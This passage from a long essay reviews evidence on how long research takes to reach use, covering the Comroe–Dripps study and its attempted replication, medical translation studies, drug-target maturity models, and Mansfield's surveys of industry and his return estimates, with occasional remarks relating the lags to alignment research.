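| Heart massage without opening the chest | 1878 | 1960 | 82 |
| Measuring lung volume with hydrogen | 1800 | 1940s | 140 or more |
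| Artificial ventilation | 1543 | 1915 | 372 |

Most of these are cases that Comroe and Dripps found surprising, so they don't show what is typical, but they help show why lags happen. Alexis Carrel developed nearly all the techniques of modern blood vessel surgery between 1902 and 1910. He published in English in journals that surgeons read, and won the Nobel Prize in 1912, but surgeons made almost no use of his work for 30 years. The classic reports of "new" operations in the 1950s did not mention him. Howell had to translate the 1899 paper on electric shocks into English before it influenced colleagues working on the same problem in his own laboratory in 1930.

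*Development and Diffusion of Medical Technology* attributes the long lags in most of the cases that Comroe and Battelle studied to gaps in knowledge or a missing technology, rather than to such neglect. For example, Battelle recorded a long lag for kidney transplants, but doctors had no drugs to stop the body from rejecting a new kidney until shortly before they attempted the operation in people. Carrel found the surgery itself easy, but said in 1912 that lasting success would have to wait for more basic research on why the body rejects tissue from others.

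The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that such lags are measured from the wrong date, because nobody could have applied the idea at that point. That is reasonable for finding avoidable delay. But for predicting when an idea will reach use, the lag should include the wait for whatever else the idea needed. Foundational alignment research may also have to wait for the systems it is meant for.

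### Smith's objections

In 1987 Richard Smith, then an assistant editor of the *British Medical Journal*, called the Comroe–Dripps study unscientific. The neuroscientist Dario Ringach's defense of the study, *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (Speaking of Research, 2010), includes Smith's complaints about the first step at length. Smith objected that Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose the 40 physicians, or whether 40 was the number they asked or the number who replied. He also wanted to know why they had asked only physicians, how many specialists had voted, and how they had combined the votes.

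These gaps probably matter less than Smith suggested. Any reasonable panel in the 1970s would have put open heart surgery and antibiotics on the list. The later steps needed more judgment, and Grant and colleagues, who drew heavily on Smith's critique, found them just as poorly documented. Comroe and Dripps did not explain how they narrowed 4,000 articles to 2,500 or how they checked their classifications. They conceded that many articles did not fit neatly into one category and that an analyst's expectations could affect the result, which is a serious problem because both of them had strong expectations. Dripps died in October 1973, when classifying the key articles was still only a plan, so Comroe probably did much of it without him.

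In one partial check, outside reviewers chose their own key articles for 42 of the chronological tables. They picked an average of 8.4 per table, while Comroe and Dripps picked 6.7, but the published figures don't show how often the two groups picked the same articles. Hindsight did better on this point, because Isenson reported how far the two teams that studied the same torpedo agreed.

Smith regretted that nobody had followed the study with larger and better ones, and argued that funders needed research on research.

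### The attempt to repeat the study

Grant, Green and Mason tried to replicate the Comroe–Dripps study while working in the policy unit of the Wellcome Trust. The Trust is a British charity that funds a great deal of basic biomedical research, so they had no obvious reason to want a low figure for basic research's contribution. An earlier article on the project, *Factors that lead to advances in neonatal intensive care* (Mason, Green and Grant, 2001), described the Comroe–Dripps study as the only one so far to compare the clinical benefits of basic and applied research.

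They chose the intensive care of newborn babies, a field with a short and successful history. Deaths of newborns in the UK had fallen from 59 per 1,000 births in 1940 to 7 in 1990. They picked the main advances using a Delphi survey, in which experts vote in repeated rounds. The first round drew 21 replies from people who had attended a seminar on the field's history, and the second drew 31 from a wider group. They sent the final questionnaire to 1,758 doctors, nurses and other staff, and 45% replied.

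This step worked reasonably well and answered most of Smith's questions about the vote. Mechanical ventilation came first with 643 votes. Replacement surfactant, a substance that keeps the air sacs of immature lungs from collapsing, came second. Antenatal steroids, drugs given to women in early labor to help the baby's lungs mature, came third, though an office error had put them on the questionnaire twice, which may have raised their rank. The team studied these three and, after talking to their sponsors, added intravenous feeding and ultrasound, which had come sixth and tenth.

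Grant and colleagues then began mapping how the top three advances had developed, but ran into two problems they could not solve.

The researchers who tried to replicate the study could not decide where a body of essential knowledge ends. The Comroe–Dripps definition produced much the same sequence every time if they applied it strictly, from a basic discovery through animal and human trials to practice, but it included almost anything if they applied it loosely. For example, doctors had known about antenatal steroids for years but adopted them widely only after a statistical analysis combined the results of many trials. Under the loose definition, the statisticians who invented that kind of analysis had produced essential knowledge for the care of newborns, and so had the mathematicians whose work they built on.

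The replication team also found no reproducible way to choose the articles. Their literature searches grew unpredictably, and they had no rule for deciding which papers were key. They concluded that the original study, as reported, was "not repeatable, reliable or valid".

The first of those three words is well supported, because a careful team with two years and expert advisers could not work out what Comroe and Dripps had done. But a result can be correct even if nobody can reconstruct the method behind it, and the team did not reclassify the original articles or ask a new panel about heart and lung medicine. Their failure removes a reason to trust the 62% figure, but it is not evidence that the true figure is lower.

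### Following citations instead

The team didn't want to waste the survey, so they switched to a method that anyone with the same database could repeat. For each of the five advances, they searched for papers published from 1995 to 1999, which they called generation 1. They collected everything those papers cited and kept the most cited 5% as generation 2. They did this twice more, to reach generation 4. For surfactant, the 321 papers in generation 1 cited 5,402 different papers. The top 5% would have been 270 papers, but the team kept 306 because of ties.

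They classified each paper by its journal, using a standard four-level scheme that runs from "clinical observation" to "basic". They reported that between 2% and 21% of the research in generation 4 was basic, but their table gives 23% for steroids, so the upper figure should be 23%.

A larger problem is that the scheme did not cover many of the journals. The last column below excludes the papers the team could not classify.

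| Advance | Basic, share of all generation 4 papers | Unclassified | Basic, share of classified papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 18% | 36% | 28% |
| Replacement surfactant | 21% | 46% | 39% |
| Antenatal steroids | 23% | 39% | 37% |
| Intravenous feeding | 4% | 55% | 9% |
| Ultrasound | 2% | 39% | 3% |

If all the unclassified papers were basic, which is an extreme assumption, the shares would range from 41% to 67%. The surfactant data therefore do not rule out the original 62%.

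Where the line between levels is drawn matters just as much. The scheme treats *Immunology* as a journal of "clinical investigation", although most of its papers report basic research, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Ringach's article. Counting that whole level as basic would raise the share for surfactant from 39% of classified papers to 72%. This surely goes too far in the other direction, since the level also includes more clinical journals.

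Because so many papers had no level, the team tried a second measure, assuming that universities do basic research and hospitals do clinical research. In generation 4, 35% to 49% of the papers had a university address and no hospital address. The assumption is crude, but under it, the share of basic research for four of the five advances is about twice the highest figure from the first measure.

### What the 17 years measures

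The report's summary puts the basic share at 2% to 21% "after a time-lag of about 17 years". This lag is the difference between the median publication years of generation 1 and generation 4, not the time from discovery to use. It was 17 years for ventilation, steroids and ultrasound, 13 for surfactant and 21 for intravenous feeding.

This number depends on stopping at four generations. Stopping at three would have given 10 to 16 years, and a fifth generation would have added several more. Grant and colleagues acknowledged that going further back would lengthen the period. They were struck that the figure nearly matched the 17 years from a study of clinical guidelines, but Grant had also led that study, using the same four-generation method. The match mostly shows that the typical gap between a medical paper and the papers it cited was about the same in both collections.

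Much of the lag in the steroids case was the time doctors took to accept existing evidence, not time spent on research. In 1969 Graham Liggins reported that when he gave pregnant sheep hormones to start labor, their premature lambs unexpectedly had well-inflated lungs. Many untreated premature lambs died because they could not breathe properly. The first human trial was published in 1972. Grant and colleagues date widespread clinical use to 1999, which makes the lag 30 years, only three of which came before that trial.

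The median generation 4 paper on steroids dates from 1980, 11 years after the sheep experiments and eight years after the first trial. At least half of the papers in this generation, the oldest in the collection, were therefore published after the discovery that started the field. Like Hindsight's 20-year window, the method gives a low share for basic research partly because it mostly samples the years after that research was complete.

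### Cautions and defenses

Grant and colleagues said much of this themselves. They warned readers against overinterpreting their results, called the journal levels crude, and noted that keyword searches had let in irrelevant papers. An adviser checked 280 of the generation 1 papers on steroids and found that 56 had little or nothing to do with the subject. The team also said they were not arguing against funding basic research, but they concluded that the Comroe–Dripps study was not good enough evidence for spending more on it. By then, basic research had grown from 42% to 61% of the civil research budget of Britain's research councils in seven years.

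News coverage focused on the original study's failure. Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) reported that policymakers could not rely on evidence that had helped persuade them to fund basic biomedical research around the world. Opponents of animal experiments later cited the low percentages, which led Ringach to write his defense.

Ringach accepted that the 1976 paper lacked detail but thought the gaps were minor and that researchers could fill them in sensibly. The experience of Grant's team counts against this. Ringach's criticisms of the citation method are stronger. Comroe and Dripps had listed only 21 key studies in the development of the electrocardiogram between 1900 and 1967, about one every three years, so a method that keeps hundreds of papers per generation will mostly collect ordinary ones. A paper's citation count is also a poor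 guide to whether an advance depended on it. Grant told Ringach by email that he had come to think his way of classifying research was "too crude", though he knew of no other way to do it from citation data. Speaking of Research also argued against comparing the two percentages at all, because one study used more categories than the other and classified about 40% of papers as "unknown".

Ringach's points undermine the 2% to 21% but do little to support the 62%. A better test of the original figure would be to have several readers who do not know the published result classify the same random sample of the 529 articles, using the published definitions, and to report how often they agree. This would be fairly cheap, but it would check only the classification. The choice of the 529 articles would still rest on the judgment of Comroe, Dripps and their consultants.

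## How long medical discoveries take to reach patients

Few medical discoveries that promise a new treatment lead to one within 20 years. The best-known evidence comes from *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, in which Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues followed up on 101 articles published in leading journals between 1979 and 1983. By October 2002, 27 of the 101 promised technologies had been tested in at least one published randomized trial, and 19 had a favorable result in one. Five were licensed for clinical use, and doctors were using only one of them extensively.

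There were so few successes that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. The 5% also comes from a select group of articles, since the six journals included *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*. But the team looked only for the promised technology, so a discovery that failed as a treatment but helped other scientists find a different one would still count as a failure. The 5% therefore probably understates how often the research was useful in some way.

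The strongest predictor of clinical testing was a link to industry. When one of an article's authors worked for a company, the technology moved into clinical testing about eight times as fast (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). In *Materializing research promises* (2004), John Ioannidis, a member of the team, suggested that companies mostly develop research they have taken part in from the beginning, and rarely pick up academic discoveries made without them. Alternatively, companies may have joined the projects that were already closest to a product.

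Ioannidis also suggested that the success rate was low because many of the promises may have been premature. Basic scientists of the period typically studied one or a few biological pathways, while most common diseases involve dozens or hundreds of genes. This explanation would mean that few useful treatments went undeveloped, whereas many did if the problem was that companies ignored good academic work.

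A technology that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to lead to one later. But follow-up lasted only about 20 years for each article, so this result does not rule out later revivals, like that of Carrel's surgical techniques after 30 years of neglect.

### The lag for celebrated treatments

In 2008 Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ioannidis and two colleagues published a study in *Science* that worked backward from 32 treatments. They chose treatments that were claimed to be effective in articles published between 1990 and 2004 and cited at least 1,000 times. For each treatment, they looked for the earliest publication or patent describing its preparation, isolation or synthesis.

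The median lag from that description to the first highly cited article was 24 years, with the middle half between 14 and 44 years, according to Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*. The median was 27 years when measured from the first description of any drug in the same class.

The median lag was 44 years for claims that later studies contradicted or found exaggerated, compared with about 17 years for claims that held up. Vitamin E and estrogens, for example, had been available for decades before researchers claimed in the 1990s that they greatly improved survival. In such cases, the lag is the time until someone proposed a new and mistaken use for an old substance. Seventeen years is therefore a better estimate for treatments that work, although their lags ranged from 4 to 50 years.

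The fastest case was an HIV drug that blocks one of the virus's enzymes. It went from patent through clinical trials in four years, Hopkin reported in *Drugs Move Slowly through Development Pipeline*. The researchers thought the team's mix of basic and clinical scientists may have helped. But the four years start with the patent, so they leave out the earlier research on the virus and the enzyme.

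*The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008) points out that the 1,000-citation rule also excluded bone marrow transplants, antibody drugs for cancer and all genetic tests, and probably favored treatments for common or prominent diseases. The measured delay ends with a highly cited paper, which can appear before or after the treatment enters ordinary use.

One widely repeated figure from this study is almost certainly a misprint. The table compiled by Morris and colleagues gives a range of 0 to 221 years for the middle half of the lags from first description to first specific use. But the first report of a use can't come later than the famous paper about it, and three quarters of the famous papers appeared within 44 years of the first description.

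### Why the share that never arrives matters

Even among the discoveries in the 2003 cohort, which had looked promising, only 5% led to a license within about 20 years. The 2008 study therefore doesn't show that a medical discovery has about an even chance of proving itself within 24 years.

Slowness explains only a small part of this gap. A little over half of the treatments that held up in the 2008 study probably had lags of less than 20 years. If the 101 discoveries followed the same pattern, the five licensed by 2002 would be a little over half of the eventual successes, which would total about nine. This estimate is rough because the two studies use different start and end points. The finding about the first 10 to 12 years also suggests that nine may be too many.

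On these figures, eliminating every delay would have raised the 20-year success rate from 5% to about 9%. More than 90 of the discoveries would still have produced no licensed treatment. Anyone judging a new discovery in 1983 should have worried much more about whether it would ever work than how long it would take.

### Newer studies that follow research forward

*How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?* (Waters and Prasad, 2021) studied a similar cohort of 88 cancer articles from 1999 to 2009 that used words such as "breakthrough" and described an experimental therapy or preventive treatment. After a median of 15 years, doctors had adopted the therapies from 17 of the articles (19%). Industry funding was again associated with adoption, which followed 5 of the 11 articles that reported such funding and 6 of the 59 that did not.

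The median lag for the adopted therapies was only 4.4 years, largely because Waters and Prasad included reviews and early human trials. Eight of the 17 articles appeared less than two and a half years before approval. For example, they matched bevacizumab, a drug US regulators approved for colon cancer in February 2004, to a 2003 paper on cutting off a tumor's blood supply. That gave a lag of 0.4 years, but the lag is 33 years if measured from Judah Folkman's 1971 paper, which proposed attacking tumors this way.

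Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, collected therapies from 122 reviews of animal research. Of the 281 therapies first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, 50% had reached some kind of human study, 40% a randomized trial and 5% approval. The median lags for therapies that reached these stages were five, seven and ten years, respectively. The ten-year figure is uncertain because only 14 therapies in the whole collection had been approved, and the statistical analysis gave no upper limit for it.

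For 31% of the therapies studied in humans, the first animal experiment came after the human study. Animal research therefore doesn't always come early, and a study that assumes it does will sometimes measure a negative lag. Ineichen and colleagues also warn that people may be more likely to review translation in fields that have had some success, which would make their translation rates too high.

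The most recent and most pessimistic study is *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026). It followed up 1,257 studies from 1990 to 2010 that tested treatments for burns, spinal cord damage and other acute injuries in small animals. A fifth of the studies led to human trials. Of the 83 drugs from this group with enough data to judge, three (3.6%) won approval as new drugs for the injury studied.

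They present the 3.6% as the success rate for new therapies from animal research, but all 83 drugs had already reached human trials, so the rate for all drugs tested in animals must be lower. If a fifth of those drugs reached human trials, as a fifth of the studies did, the rate would be about 0.7%.

| Study | Starting group | Follow-up | Reached human trials | Approved or adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
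| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 2003 | 101 promising basic science articles | about 20 years | 27% (randomized) | 5% |
| Waters and Prasad | 88 promising cancer articles | median 15 years | – | 19% |
| Ineichen and colleagues | 281 therapies tested in animals | at least 10 years | 50% (40% randomized) | 5% |
| Entwistle and colleagues | 1,257 animal studies of acute injuries | at least 15 years | 20% | 3 of the 83 drugs that reached trials |

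The cancer cohort's rate is probably higher mostly because the cohort starts later in development. Rates also differ by field. Ineichen and colleagues found that 20% of cancer therapies reached approval, compared with only 1% of therapies for diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke.

### Where the 17 years comes from

People often say that research takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris and colleagues found three sources that reported this number, each based on a different measure.

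| Source | Start | End | How they got the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balas and Boren (2000) | Submission of a study to a journal | Use in practice | Added up the lengths of stages from separate studies |
| Grant and colleagues (2003) | Papers four citation generations back | Recent papers on newborn care | Compared median publication years |
| Wratschko (2009) | Discovery of a drug | Sale | Took a range from earlier literature |

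One stage in Balas and Boren's total took 6 to 13 years in the underlying study. Morris and colleagues calculate that allowing for this range would make the total 17 to 23 years. For Wratschko, their table gives a range of 10 to 17 years with a mean of 12, so 17 is the maximum. The 2008 study of celebrated treatments also gives a figure of 17 years, but for a different interval.

The agreement is therefore a coincidence, and we can learn little about basic research from it. Balas and Boren's interval, the one closest to the popular claim, begins after researchers have finished a study and written it up. Morris and colleagues struggled to find research that measured lags within basic science or between basic science and the first human tests. Of the 23 papers they reviewed, only Balas and Boren's followed research all the way into practice.

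Even within one specialty, the lag varies too much for a single average to describe it well. It took six years for a review of the evidence to lead to a standard recommendation for clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Meanwhile, doctors gave heart attack patients lidocaine for 25 years to prevent irregular heartbeats without any evidence that it worked, so the lag from evidence to use was negative or undefined.

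### Dividing a history into overlapping tracks

To add up the stages, Balas and Boren had to assume that each one begins when the previous one ends. Hanney and colleagues started with a similar model, which treats a treatment's history as a series of dated events, but found a problem when they planned to apply it to real cases. The model assumed one key study at each stage, which worked reasonably well for drugs, but a psychological therapy might have several related studies spread over many years.

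They replaced the single line with tracks that can run at the same time: laboratory discovery, research on people, reviews of the evidence, policy and clinical practice. Laboratory research on a drug usually continues after human trials begin, and health services have policies on a disease long before a new treatment arrives.

This method lets one distinguish the time spent working within a track from the time it takes to get to the next. A five-year trial and a five-year wait for a trial to start add the same amount to the total, but a funder might be able to shorten the wait without weakening the evidence. Hanney and colleagues tested the method on seven histories in heart disease and mental health, which is enough to show that it is workable but too few to show how long the waits usually are.

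### Drugs and the maturity of a research area

The studies above mostly start the clock at a particular publication. McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, tried to avoid choosing one. They took the 138 new drugs that US regulators approved from 2010 to 2014 and counted the papers on each drug's target, usually a protein that the drug acts on. If *N* is the total number of papers up to time *t*, their model is

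log *N* = log *L* ÷ (1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))).

*L* is the number of papers the field will eventually reach, *r* sets the speed of growth, and *t*₀ is the midpoint. Plotted as log *N*, the curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly at first, grows roughly exponentially for a long period, then levels off. The "initiation" point is where the curve bends upward most sharply, and the "established" point is where it bends back most sharply. These points fall 1.32/*r* years before and after the midpoint.

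Suppose a field will eventually produce 10,000 papers. The formula puts initiation at 7 papers, the midpoint at 100 and the established point at about 1,430. The median time from initiation to the established point in the study was 25 years. At that pace, the number of papers in this field would double about every 3.3 years between those two points. "Established" is a rather modest standard, because 86% of the field's papers would still be unwritten.

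The model fitted the targets of 102 of the drugs. The median drug entered clinical trials 28 or 29 years after initiation and was approved after 36. These lags are longer than most others partly because initiation comes so early. The model's initiation date for the cystic fibrosis drug ivacaftor is 1976, years before anyone had identified the protein the drug acts on. On average, initiation came 12 years before the publication that another team had chosen as the start for many of the same drugs. That team found a median lag to approval of 22 years, so the two results are roughly consistent given their different starting points.

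Mark Fishman and colleagues also found a long lag when they traced 28 major drugs back to the basic discoveries behind them. On average, approval came more than three decades after the discovery (Harvard Medicine, 2025).

McNamee and colleagues found that none of the 102 drugs won approval before its target reached the established point. Drugs that entered trials after that point spent an average of 8.5 years in development, compared with 11.5 years for those that entered earlier. The team suggests that publication slows once researchers have answered the main questions about a target, and that those answers make it easier to design a drug and a trial.

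This is plausible, but the data support it less than they seem to. Every drug that entered trials early won approval after the established point, so its development period spanned that point. Periods that span a given date tend to be longer than periods that start after it, even if the date has no importance. Similarly, someone who reaches a bus stop at a random moment is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than a short one. This effect could explain some or all of the three-year difference.

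The sample also leaves out 19 drugs whose targets did not fit the curve, perhaps in some cases because publication on those targets had not yet slowed. Since it contains only approved drugs, it can't show whether drugs for immature targets fail more often. Earlier work with the same model did include failures. It found that early antibody and gene therapy programs all failed, and that successful products entered trials only as the technology approached the established point. This is better evidence that maturity matters, though nobody has yet shown that the model can predict success in advance.

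### How much of the delay comes from trials and regulators?

For the typical drug in the study by McNamee and colleagues, about 28 of the 36 years passed before the first clinical trial, and trials and approval took about 8.

Regulatory review takes up only a small part of the eight years. Morris and colleagues tabulate two studies of American drugs in which companies took about six years from the start of clinical testing to apply for approval, and the regulator took another 1.5 to 2 years to grant it. Regulators also affect how long the first six years take, because they decide how much testing a company must do.

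Recent figures for the clinical stage are similar. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* reports a median of 7.9 years from the first trial to approval across nine companies. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* reports that 22 new cancer treatments in German guidelines took an average of about nine years to go from first human trial to recommendation. Recommendations that relied on a large final-stage trial came only 1.7 years after publication.

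With steroids for premature birth, by contrast, nearly all of the lag came after the first human trial.

Missing knowledge explains some of the years before the first trial. Nobody could design a drug against the hepatitis C virus until scientists identified it in the late 1980s. But the timelines don't show how much of the remaining time was spent waiting for knowledge and how much was spent waiting for money or interest. Industry involvement gave an advantage in both the 2003 cohort and the cancer cohort, which suggests that the wait for money or interest was often important.

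Trials also show whether a treatment that works in animals works in people. Progesterone reduced brain damage in dozens of rodent studies, but it did no better than a placebo for patients with head injuries in two large trials reported in 2014, as Entwistle and colleagues recount. Without the trials, patients might have received progesterone sooner, but it would not have helped them.

The 2003 cohort can be used to study outright failure as well as delay. Of the 96 discoveries that had no license by 2002, 74 had never reached a published randomized trial. Regulators had not rejected those 74, although the expected cost of trials may have discouraged companies from running them. The other 22 had been through at least one such trial, and 14 of them had a favorable result.

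Alignment research has no equivalent of drug approval, so the years before the first trial are the closer comparison, but medical researchers have measured those years least well.

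## Asking companies: Mansfield's surveys

The best-known estimate of the lag for industry as a whole comes from Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, who surveyed companies. In *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), he reported that about a tenth of their new products and processes had depended on recent academic research, with an average lag of about seven years. But "recent" meant within 15 years, so the companies could not report a longer lag.

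### What the companies reported

Mansfield drew a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven manufacturing industries. Together they made about a third of those industries' sales. He asked their top research executives about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. His main question was what share of these the firm would have developed at least a year later, or not at all, without academic research done in the 15 years before the launch. All 76 firms eventually answered, some after considerable negotiation.

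The lags in the table run from the academic finding to the first commercial introduction.

| Industry | Firms | New products that depended on recent academic research | New processes that did | Mean lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 6 | 27% | 29% | 8.8 |
| Instruments | 7 | 16% | 2% | 4.2 |
| Metals | 6 | 13% | 12% | 9.8 |
| Information processing | 25 | 11% | 11% | 7.0 |
| Electrical equipment | 14 | 6% | 3% | 5.3 |
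| Chemicals | 15 | 4% | 2% | 6.8 |
| Oil | 3 | 1% | 1% | – |
| Average of the industries | | 11% | 9% | 7.0 |

The companies said that academic research had given "very substantial aid" to another 8% of products and 6% of processes. They could have developed these without the research, but it would have taken much more time and money. The average lag for this group was 6.4 years.

Mansfield's question covers inventions made at universities and also products that companies developed by building on academic research. Academic chemists worked out the basic chemistry of silicon compounds, for example, and companies later used it to make silicones. In an earlier study, the consulting firm Gellman Associates counted only innovations that began as university inventions, and found that they made up about 7% of innovations in the same industries.

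The differences in lag between industries are not very reliable, because some of the samples are tiny. The 9.8 years for metals comes from six firms, and the lag for metals innovations that only received substantial aid is 5.1 years. Firm size is a better predictor. Outside metals, Mansfield's statistical model gives a lag of about 6 years for a firm with $1 billion in annual sales and 9.5 years for one with $10 billion.

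### Why the lag came out at seven years

The 15-year limit leaves out longer lags. The companies' average of 7 years is close to the 8 years that a 15-year window produced in the example of the 40 discoveries. The average is therefore weak evidence about how long academic research usually takes to reach industry.

Mansfield noted that some observers, particularly in the drug industry, thought the 15-year limit was too short because academic research often takes longer than that to reach practical use. He chose it to be conservative. He was mainly trying to estimate an economic return, and at an interest rate of 20%, a dollar of benefit 20 years from now is worth only about 3 cents today. He also doubted that the effects of old science were a good guide to the present.

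The limit also affects the shares. A product that depended on academic work from 20 years earlier, but on none more recent, counted as not depending on academic research.

The lag is also short because when a product needed several academic findings, Mansfield measured the lag from the last one. Suppose a product launched in 1985 relied on findings from 1971, 1974 and 1980. Its lag would be 5 years, though the first finding was 14 years old. The longer interval is the better guide to how long a new theoretical result will take to reach use.

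The figure for drugs shows how late the measured lag can begin. Trials and regulatory review take about 8 years for a typical drug, so a lag of 8.8 years from the last academic finding to the first sale would put that finding only about a year before the first human trial.

The best evidence that the limit mattered little comes from Gellman Associates, who set no such limit and found an average lag of 7.2 years for innovations from 1953 to 1973. Mansfield found this reassuring but noted that the two sets of data differed in many ways. The biggest difference is probably that a university invention is already close to a product. Companies with fewer than 100 employees introduced almost 60% of the innovations from academic research in the Gellman data, and Mansfield thought some of these companies probably existed to exploit the research. Such cases would likely have short lags with or without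 a limit.

Mansfield also collected only each firm's average lag, so his results can't show what share of the lags were under five years or how many were close to the limit.

### From the lag to a 28% return

Mansfield used the seven years to estimate society's rate of return on academic research. This is the interest rate at which the later benefits, discounted back to the year of the spending, are worth exactly what the research cost. Let *C* be the world's annual spending on academic research in 1975–78, leaving out the social sciences and psychology, and let *X* be the annual benefit from the innovations that resulted. The rate of return is the value of *i* that solves

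*X* × [1/(1 + *i*)⁷ + 1/(1 + *i*)⁸ + … + 1/(1 + *i*)¹⁴] = *C*.

The benefits start in year 7 because of the lag. They stop after eight years because Mansfield assumed that, without the academic research, the same products and processes would have arrived eight years later. This was cautious, because the companies thought the delay would have averaged at least nine years.

To estimate *X*, Mansfield began with innovations introduced from 1982 to 1985 that depended on recent academic research. In 1985, the new products had sales of about $24 billion, from which he estimated the profits, and the new processes saved about $7.2 billion. He added half of the profits and savings from innovations that such research had substantially aided, then doubled the result to cover the rest of the world. He also assumed that buyers of the new products gained eight times as much as the sellers earned in profit.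 He divided the total by four to get the benefit from a single year's innovations.

The estimated return was 28%. Leaving out the gains to buyers lowers it to 10%, and also leaving out the innovations that had only received substantial aid from academic research lowers it to 5%.

The return is also sensitive to the lag. A return of 28% means each dollar of research yielded about $1.43 a year for eight years, starting in year 7. If the same benefits had started in year 20, the return would have been about 11%. The 15-year limit does not inflate the 28%, because Mansfield counted the cost of all academic research, including work that companies would not use for decades, but only the benefits of the part they used quickly.

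The George H. W. Bush administration cited the 28% figure in two budget proposals to support more spending on basic research. A House committee then asked the Congressional Budget Office, which analyzes spending for Congress, to review the estimate. The resulting memorandum, Philip Webre's *A Review of Edwin Mansfield's Estimate of the Rate of Return* (1993), describes the method as generally sensible but the figure as only a rough order of magnitude.

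Webre's main caution was that 28% is an average return on all academic research, so it does not show what an extra dollar would earn. Companies mostly used the work of prominent, well-funded scientists, while a budget increase might go mainly to unknown ones. He also pointed out that the estimate makes the return too high by omitting the cost of the national laboratories, where many academics do part of their work, but too low by omitting the value of the students who learn by doing research.

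One of Webre's objections, that the benefits included only those to American firms, seems mistaken, because the 1991 paper doubles the American figure to allow for the rest of the world.

Mansfield called his own estimate "at best a very crude beginning". In a later paper, *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, he described similar estimates for industrial research as "very frail reeds on which to base policy conclusions".

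### Is this a lag for basic research?

Webre also doubted that the results applied to basic research, because of the 15-year limit and a second survey. For that survey, published as *Academic Research Underlying Industrial Innovations* (1995), Mansfield asked 66 firms to name the academics whose work had contributed most to their new products in the 1980s. Webre reports that most of the 321 academics named worked in applied fields, such as engineering, computer science and chemistry. He suggested that 28% might be better described as the return on academic research in applied fields.

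Other surveys of research managers support the same conclusion. The National Academies' *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014) describes two in which nearly all the university fields managers rated as important were in engineering or applied science.

Later reviews have not always made this distinction. In *The benefits from publicly funded research* (2007), Ben Martin and Puay Tang describe the academic research in Mansfield's surveys as mostly basic and treat his results as evidence about basic research. This is partly justified, because the academics in the second survey said that federal agencies paid for their more fundamental work and that this work interacted a great deal with their applied work. But the seven-year figure applies at best to basic research by people who were also working on problems close to industry's.

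### The 1998 update

Mansfield's 1998 update, also called *Academic research and industrial innovation*, covers innovations from 1986 to 1994 at 77 firms, with the machinery industry in place of oil. Schneider and Sørensen (2017) report in *Contribution of academic research to innovation and growth* that the share of new products that depended on recent academic research rose from 11% to 15%, and the share of new processes from 9% to 11%. The average lag fell from seven years to six.

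Martin and Tang present these changes as a trend, but Mansfield called the overall results "very similar" to the earlier ones. Part of the rise in the shares comes from replacing oil, which had the lowest shares in the first survey. Without oil, that survey's averages would have been about 13% for products and 10% for processes. Chance could explain much of the rest. The standard errors in the first survey were about 2 percentage points for the shares and 0.6 years for the lag. If the second survey was about as precise, a rise of 4 points or a fall of one year would not be surprising even if nothing had changed.

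The change in the industries surveyed is a less likely explanation for the shorter lag. The first average did not include oil, because the oil companies could not supply reliable dates. If the other six industries had kept their old lags, the average lag in machinery would have had to be less than four years, shorter than in any industry in the first survey, to bring the overall average down to six.

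If the fall was real, it may reflect a change in what academics were studying. According to Schneider and Sørensen, Mansfield suggested that universities were doing more applied, short-term research and working more closely with companies. His second survey gives this some support. Webre reports that the electronics academics in it said the federal government supplied roughly 80% of their research money in the 1970s, and industry roughly 80% in the 1980s. A shift toward applied research would shorten the average lag even if each kind of research took as long as before.

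### The German survey

In 1996, researchers put a version of Mansfield's question to about 2,300 German manufacturing companies, some with as few as five employees. They asked about innovations from 1993 to 1995, and counted research at public laboratories as well as universities. *Public Research and Industrial Innovations in Germany* (Beise and Stahl, 1998) reports that just under 9% of the companies that had introduced innovations said at least one of them had depended on recent public research. In industries that spend heavily on research, the figure was 16%. Products that depended on public research accounted for less than 5% of all new-product sales.

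Beise and Stahl's 9% is a share of companies, while Mansfield's 11% is a share of products, so the two results are not directly comparable, although Beise and Stahl considered them similar. If 1 of a company's 20 new products had depended on public research, that company would count fully toward the German 9%, but would have reported 5% to Mansfield. Public research therefore probably contributed to a smaller share of innovations in the German sample than in Mansfield's. This is unsurprising, because the German sample included many small companies that did little research.

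The German survey did not measure lags, so it can't confirm the seven-year lag. It also set no limit on how old "recent" research could be. Beise and Stahl thought their survey had captured only short-term effects, and cited a statistical study that found lags of 10 to 30 years.

### What managers can and cannot know

A research manager can usually say when a product went on sale, and often which outside results the development team used. But about a fifth of the German companies that had relied on public research did not say what kind of institution it came from. Beise and Stahl suggest that some did not know and others wanted to keep it secret. A company that copies a rival's product may also not know that the rival relied on public research. Managers may also be biased toward their own company's work, according to Martin's slides for *Assessing the Impact of Basic Research on Society and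 the Economy* (2007).

The German answers also suggest that managers mostly notice research done with industry in mind. The companies most often named the Fraunhofer Society, whose institutes do applied research under contract. The Max Planck Society, which concentrates on basic research, employed almost as many scientists (about 3,000, compared with Fraunhofer's 3,300), but only one company named one of its institutes. Max Planck research may have been less useful to industry, or it may have reached companies through textbooks, new instruments or other scientists' papers, which would have given managers no reason to name it.

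Training is probably the largest omission from Mansfield's surveys. Martin and Tang think the knowledge that trained people carry is as important as published results, and Isenson also thought education was an important route from older science to weapons. But an engineer may not count a theory they learned as a student as a contribution from academic research.

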